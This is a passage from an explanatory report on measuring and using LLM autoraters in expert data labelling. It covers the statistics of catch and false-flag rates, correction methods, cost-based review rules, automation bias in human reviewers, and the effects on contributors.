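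A supplier needs around 66 errors to measure a catch rate of about 78% to within 10 percentage points, so it needs to label more than 700 items if 9% are wrong. To get within 5 points, it needs about 264 errors and 2,900 items. Separate results for three subjects require about three times as many items.

These figures are compatible with Omar and colleagues' finding that 100 items are often enough, because their replacement test measures overall agreement, to which every item contributes. At a base rate of 9%, 100 items contain only about nine errors, so an autorater could pass the test while its catch rate remained largely unknown.

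### Correcting an estimated error rate

Once a supplier knows an autorater's catch rate and false-flag rate, it can estimate how many items in a new batch are wrong without having experts check them all. The flags come from two sources:

share flagged = catch rate × share wrong + false-flag rate × (1 − share wrong)

Solving this equation for the share of wrong items gives the whole-batch correction from the section on scores and confidence, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If an autorater with a catch rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 20% flags 30% of a batch, the true share is (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20), or about 17%. In a batch of 1,000 items, the autorater flags 133 of the 167 wrong items and 167 of the 833 sound ones. The uncorrected flag rate therefore overstates the number of errors by 80%.

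The margin of error is wide if the two rates come from a small study. With 18 wrong and 182 sound items, the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, even for a very large batch, so the true figure behind the 17% estimate could be anywhere from 7% to 27%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-flag rate, which is measured more precisely than the other rate but applies to far more items, since most items are sound.

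The correction can also produce impossible results. If the autorater had flagged only 15% of the batch, the formula would give −8%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two rates for one catalogue was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected estimates for that catalogue were negative.

The method also assumes that the catch rate and false-flag rate are the same in the new batch as in the validation sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that, under this assumption, the correction works even if the new batch has a different error rate from the validation sample. But Fiedler found that the catch and false-flag rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. In biology, J was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers but 0.53 for those of Qwen 2.5, another small model. Applying one model's rates to the other could even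 reverse the result, giving high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

A supplier that measures an autorater's error rates on one team of specialists could misjudge another team by applying the same rates to it. Suppose 10% of each team's items are wrong and the autorater catches 80% of the errors in both teams' work, but it also flags 20% of the first team's correct items and 30% of the second's, whose members write more tersely. In total, it then flags 26% of the first team's items and 35% of the second's. If the supplier uses the first team's rates to estimate the share of wrong items for both teams, it will get 10% for the first and 25% for the second.

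### Combining many autorater labels with a few expert ones

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the experts' labels and uses the autorater to make them go further. Suppose a batch has 10,000 items and experts check 200 of them, chosen at random. They find that 17% are wrong. The autorater flags 33% of those 200 items but only 30% of the whole batch, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many suspicious items. The method adjusts the experts' figure accordingly:

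share wrong = share wrong in the sample + weight × (share flagged in the batch − share flagged in the sample)

In the original version, the weight is 1, so the estimate is 17% + (30% − 33%) = 14%. A refinement called PPI++ sets the weight to make the estimate as precise as possible. The weight is closer to zero when the autorater's flags are less correlated with real errors.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the precision of each method. Their formulas give these 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a batch of 10,000 items with 200 expert labels and a true error rate of 17%:

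| Method | Catch rate 80%, false-flag rate 20% | Catch rate 93%, false-flag rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±5.2 | ±5.2 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ±9.4 | ±2.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 | ±2.5 |
| PPI++ | ±4.5 | ±2.4 |

With the weaker autorater, both Rogan and Gladen's correction and the original version of prediction-powered inference give less precise estimates than using the expert labels alone. PPI++ improves precision a little, as much as having experts label about 260 items instead of 200. If the autorater's rates are as good as those in the MKA study, PPI++ with 200 expert labels is as precise as about 970 expert labels alone.

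Prediction-powered inference requires expert labels from the batch being checked, but it doesn't assume that the autorater's catch rate and false-flag rate are the same as in an earlier study. Rogan and Gladen's correction can reuse old labels, at the risk that the rates have changed. In the standard version of prediction-powered inference, the supplier also has to choose the labelled items at random, regardless of the autorater's verdict. If experts label only flagged items, the sample will contain far too many errors, and the adjustment won't fix this. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes some newer versions that let developers decide which items to label as results come in, provided the calculation accounts for how they chose them.

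## Dividing the work between autoraters and experts

Once a supplier has measured an autorater's catch rate and false-flag rate, the supplier has to decide how much authority to give the autorater. As a *gate*, the autorater rejects items itself. As a *sorter*, it selects which items an expert checks. As an *adviser*, it comments while the contributor is still writing, and the contributor decides how to respond.

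The consequences of an autorater's mistake depend on whether it is used as a gate, a sorter or an adviser. If it flags a correct solution as wrong, a gate discards the item, a sorter takes up some of an expert's time, and an adviser makes the writer recheck a correct step. If it misses an error, a gate or a sorter lets the item through, while an adviser leaves the writer no worse off than before, unless the writer takes the lack of a flag as approval.

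### Which items are worth an expert's time

Suppose an expert's check costs $50 and finds any error, and an error that reaches the customer costs $400. If an item has a chance *p* of being wrong, delivering it unchecked costs 400 × *p* dollars on average. A check is worth its price when that exceeds $50, so the supplier should review every item whose chance of error is above 50 ÷ 400, or 12.5%. If checks find only some errors, the general rule is:

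review if chance of error > cost of a check ÷ (cost of a delivered error × share of errors that a check finds)

The autorater in the first section's example, with a catch rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 30%, is good enough to be a sorter under this rule. When 9% of items are wrong, so are 21% of the flagged items and under 3% of the unflagged ones. Experts should therefore check the flagged items and leave the rest. These are the costs for 1,000 items, if losing a sound item costs $200, the bottom of the price range that Barber and Denain heard for a training task:

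| Policy | Checks | Errors delivered | Sound items lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 90 | 0 | $36,000 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Sorter: check flagged items | 345 | 18 | 0 | $24,450 |
| Gate: reject flagged items | 0 | 18 | 273 | $61,800 |

(The table leaves out the cost of replacing items that really are wrong.)

The gate is the worst option here because nearly four out of five of its rejections are mistaken. Rejecting an item without a check makes sense only if the expected loss of sound work, (1 − *p*) × $200, is less than the $50 a check would cost. The chance of error, *p*, must then be above 75%, or above 97.5% for an item worth $2,000. A gate therefore suits clerical faults such as a missing file, where almost every flag is correct, but seldom suits disputed answers.

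The rule depends on the estimated chance of error, and a bad estimate costs money only if it falls on the wrong side of 12.5%:

| True chance of error | Autorater's estimate | Decision | Expected cost | Cost of the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | Check | $50 | $20 |
| 30% | 10% | Deliver | $120 | $50 |
| 40% | 20% | Check | $50 | $50 |

An overestimate wastes at most $50, the price of a check, while an underestimate can cost up to $350 per item. An underestimate is also harder to notice, because the supplier learns about it only through customers' complaints or random checks of passed items.

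*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Google DeepMind that used a model's confidence to decide which of its verdicts to replace with human ones. The model used web searches to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. Human verdicts replaced the model's on the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower. On those, a majority vote of people was right 71% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. The combined verdicts were 89.3% accurate on the whole set, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 80.6% for people alone.

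The gain is small because people saw only 15% of the sentences, and it may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same data. The raters were also ordinary online workers. But the experiment shows that people can improve the result even when the model is better than them on average, provided that the model is less confident in the cases where they do better. Unlike the cost rule, the method Jain and colleagues used accepted the model's label whenever its confidence was high, even if the label was that a sentence was wrong. With items worth $2,000 each, a supplier would usually want a person to look at the ones labelled wrong too.

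### Scale's live-feedback trial

Scale's live-feedback tool makes suggestions to contributors, who decide whether to change their answers. On an internal project with questions as hard as those in Humanity's Last Exam, 15% of contributors engaged with the tool, and 87% of those changed a wrong answer to the right one.

Out of 100 contributors, 15 engaged and about 13 of those (87%) corrected an answer. If each contributor had written one item, accuracy could have risen by at most 13 percentage points. The real gain was probably smaller. People who already doubted their answer may have been the most likely to engage, and some of them would have found the mistake anyway. Scale's later checks would also have caught some of the errors, and any right answers that contributors gave up would reduce the gain further.

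A controlled trial would settle most of this. The supplier would give the tool to a random half of its contributors, and experts who didn't know which half an item came from would check the final answers. The comparison would have to include everyone in each half, whether or not they used the tool, and count changes in both directions. The trial should also record how long the work took. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a similar experiment that the organisers of ICLR 2025, a large AI conference, ran on peer review. A model commented on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews, and the reviewers could revise their text or ignore the comments.

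Such a trial is expensive when few contributors use the tool. Suppose 9% of answers are wrong without the tool, 15% of contributors use it, and it removes 87% of their errors. The overall error rate then falls only to 7.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the supplier would need experts to check almost 9,000 items in each half of the trial. If more contributors used the tool, the data would contain fewer errors and the trial would need fewer expert checks.

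Specialists may also benefit less from advice than others do. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Advice makes an expert's answer less independent of models' answers. A hint that appears only when models disagree with the writer pushes the writer towards the models' answer, even if the hint doesn't reveal the correct answer.

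### Turning experts' standards into an autorater

Experts can also do their part before any checking begins, by defining what good work is. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how Forum AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, does this:

1. Senior experts judge the same model outputs in interviews and explain their reasoning.
2. A small group turns the recurring patterns into written standards with fixed rating categories.
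3. Other experts apply the standards independently. A senior expert settles disagreements, and the group rewrites any standard that keeps causing them.
4. The standards are then frozen, and engineers adjust the autorater until it reproduces the experts' labels as well as it can.
5. A separate set of labelled examples provides the final test.

Freezing the standards prevents the engineers from improving agreement by changing what the labels mean. This avoids the problem Han and Kim found, where autoraters agreed more with each other but not more with experts after a model rewrote rubric clauses.

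The company first applied the method to AI answers about the news. In one task, two experts who had not helped write the standards sorted cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and agreed at an alpha of 0.83. The autorater had an F1 of 0.81 against the labels they settled on. F1 combines precision and catch rate on a scale from 0 to 1. When judging whether an answer was politically neutral, the experts had an alpha of 0.72 and the autorater had an F1 of 0.86.

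Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to design their own graders from a short task description. These graders' agreement with the experts on which sources were bad had kappas of 0.30 and 0.03, compared with 0.79 for the expert-guided autorater. However, "bad" was defined by the experts' own categories, which the other two graders had not been given. The comparison shows that an autorater can't apply a house standard it hasn't been given, but not whether the interviews, the written rules or the labelled examples made the difference. Even the expert-guided autorater's ratings of how well whole answers were sourced had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ratings.

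For a data supplier, this method suits questions of judgement, such as whether a rubric gives enough weight to a missing legal provision. It can't help an autorater notice that a pharmacologist used the wrong logarithm. It also takes a lot of senior experts' time; the company spent several hundred hours on interviews across its subjects.

### How a verdict sways the reviewer

The cost rule assumed that an expert will find any error when checking an item, but this is less likely if the expert has already seen the autorater's rating. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label the themes of quotes from community conversations. When the workers saw no suggestions, their majority labels matched 40% of GPT-4's labels. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure was 81% to 87%, and they didn't work any faster. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.47 to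 0.79 when it was scored against the assisted labels instead of the unassisted ones, even though its own labels hadn't changed. A validation study therefore needs labels from people who haven't seen the autorater's labels.

Suggestions can sway specialists even on questions with right answers. The effect is not limited to subjective tasks such as choosing themes, or to crowd workers, who may have little reason to resist a plausible suggestion. In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, to build trust, so these results are close to a worst case.

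Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a much smaller effect with real AI predictions. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about 7% of the time, though the AI's advice improved accuracy overall. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

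Reviewers trained to be careful can still be misled by a model's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those with sound advice.

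Some errors are also much easier to miss than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked supposedly AI-extracted emissions figures against tables from company reports. They caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. If an expert's check found only 31% of errors, the threshold in the cost rule would rise from 12.5% to about 40%. The sorter's flagged items, of which 21% are wrong, would then no longer be worth checking. Specialists should do better than these participants, but the errors left in expert data are mostly conceptual.

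Half of the study's participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure wrong, and they made fewer corrections. A supplier's review form will probably have the same effect if reviewers can accept an item with one click but must explain a rejection in writing. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

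### Should the expert judge first?

A trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gives some reason to doubt the obvious remedy of hiding the autorater's verdict until the expert has recorded one. Seventy physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. Physicians without AI scored 75%. The 3-point difference could be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored about 9 points higher than those who gave their own first.

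But this model was at least as accurate as the physicians who used it, so deferring to it usually helped. Deferring to an autorater that is wrong in four out of five flags would usually not help. The physicians' diagnoses also influenced the model's. When the model was given a physician's three diagnoses first, its own list included all three in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it worked independently. If the purpose is to get two separate opinions, neither the expert nor the model should be given the other's answer first.

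Having the expert judge first also gives the supplier a record of the expert's verdicts before and after seeing the autorater's comments. The supplier can then measure whether the comments correct more wrong verdicts than they introduce. However, as *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) points out, the expert gets no help with the first judgement.

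What the expert is shown also affects their accuracy. Jain and colleagues tried nine ways of showing their model's work to the raters who handled its doubtful cases. Showing the verdict with its reasoning or confidence made raters less accurate when the model was wrong. Showing only search results and selected quotations raised accuracy from 69% to 73%, with no sign of lower accuracy when the model was wrong. For the infusion problem, this would mean showing the reviewer a plot of the drug's concentration over time, without the autorater's verdict that the answer is wrong.

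Warnings about individual cases may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* found that physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they were told how accurate ChatGPT generally was and shown a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other models. Half of the advice in the trial was wrong, so the benefit would probably be smaller with more accurate advice.

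Hiding only the doubtful verdicts is riskier. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians. It found that hiding doubtful predictions limited the damage from wrong ones but led clinicians to miss more conditions, perhaps because they took a blank space to mean that nothing was wrong. A reviewer who sees no flag on an item could likewise assume that it has no errors.

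*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) proposes testing whether reviewers still think for themselves by inserting deliberately wrong labels and rewarding people who catch them. A supplier could attach a false "looks correct" verdict to items with known errors and count how many reviewers approve them. The supplier should also mix unflagged items into each reviewer's queue, because a reviewer who receives only flagged items knows the autorater's verdict without seeing it.

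### What contributors experience

Only errors that an expert has confirmed should count against a writer. A false flag costs the supplier $50 for a check, but it can lead to unpaid revision, a lost fee or removal from the project for the writer. Suppose a supplier drops anyone who gets at least 10 flags on 20 items. With a false-flag rate of 30%, about 5% of writers who never make a mistake would be dropped by chance. If the autorater flags 40% of a writer's correct items because of their terse style, that risk rises to about 24%.

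Many contributors are in a weak position to dispute an autorater's judgment and are unlikely to spend unpaid time doing so. Workers interviewed for the 凤凰网 feature said that requirements grew while time and pay shrank from one Mercor project to the next. One writer's second rubric project paid $8 an hour less than the first and also required questions that the model would get wrong. Monitoring software could deduct time it classed as unproductive. Another worker, who had seen colleagues disappear after mentioning that a task had taken too long, switched off the timer and worked unpaid to avoid exceeding the limit.

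*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives similar evidence. In it, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Of those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The median wage was $15 an hour, so few respondents were the highly paid specialists that suppliers advertise for, but time pressure is bad for specialists' accuracy too. A union's respondents may also be unhappier than most data workers.

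A fair appeal would go to an expert who sees the item without the autorater's verdict, and the supplier would pay for the writer's time if the appeal succeeded. Such an appeal would cost about as much as an ordinary check. Beck and colleagues' result suggests that people will let wrong verdicts stand if appealing takes extra effort. The supplier might then take the small number of appeals as proof that its autorater is accurate.

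Contributors can also learn to satisfy the autorater instead of the customer. In the 凤凰网 feature, a retail specialist used chatbots to make a question harder, then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and had it reworded if it did. An adviser that gives unlimited feedback makes this easy. If an autorater misses a certain error one time in five, a writer who submits the same wrong answer in five different wordings has a 67% chance of getting it past at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. In practice they would be related, so the chance is lower, but a supplier should still limit retries, keep scores out of the feedback, and use a different autorater for the later check.

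### Re-testing when something changes

The catch rate and false-flag rate that justify a division of work can go out of date. The measurements a supplier has to repeat depend on what changed.

If the model or its prompt changes, rerunning the autorater on stored expert-checked items is enough, but the supplier should compare verdicts item by item, because totals don't show which errors each version caught. Suppose the old version caught 80 of 100 known errors and the new one catches 86. If the new version catches 10 errors that the old one missed and misses 4 that the old one caught, the improvement isn't well established. If the two versions were equally good, those 14 differences would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time.

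If the rubric changes, the stored labels may no longer be right, since experts gave them under the old wording. The experts have to relabel the affected criteria before the autorater can be tested. Relabeling can be necessary even if nobody edits the rubric, because reviewers refine their own standards as they work.

A new subject needs new items, new experts and a new test. Goldfarb and colleagues say their expert network and standards must be rebuilt for each field. Within a field, they aim to keep 65% of the test questions the same from one round to the next, so that results are comparable, and replace the rest as the subject develops. They don't publish the questions. A data supplier has a further reason to keep its test items secret, since its customers develop the models it may later use as autoraters. If it sells the items, the next model may have been trained on the corrected answers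 and could recognise an error it would not otherwise have found.

Reviewers also change with practice, so a display that helps them at first may have to be removed once they become good at the job. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more practised raters, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75% to 83%. Showing these raters the model's evidence no longer improved their work on the doubtful cases, and showing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made it worse.

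Finally, using an autorater to choose which items to check can become uneconomic when writers make fewer errors, even if its catch rate and false-flag rate stay the same. If the share of wrong items falls from 9% to 3%, the share of flagged items that are wrong falls from 21% to under 8%. That is below the 12.5% threshold, so the supplier would spend more on checking flagged items than the errors would cost it. With this autorater and these prices, the supplier breaks even when about 5% of all items are wrong.
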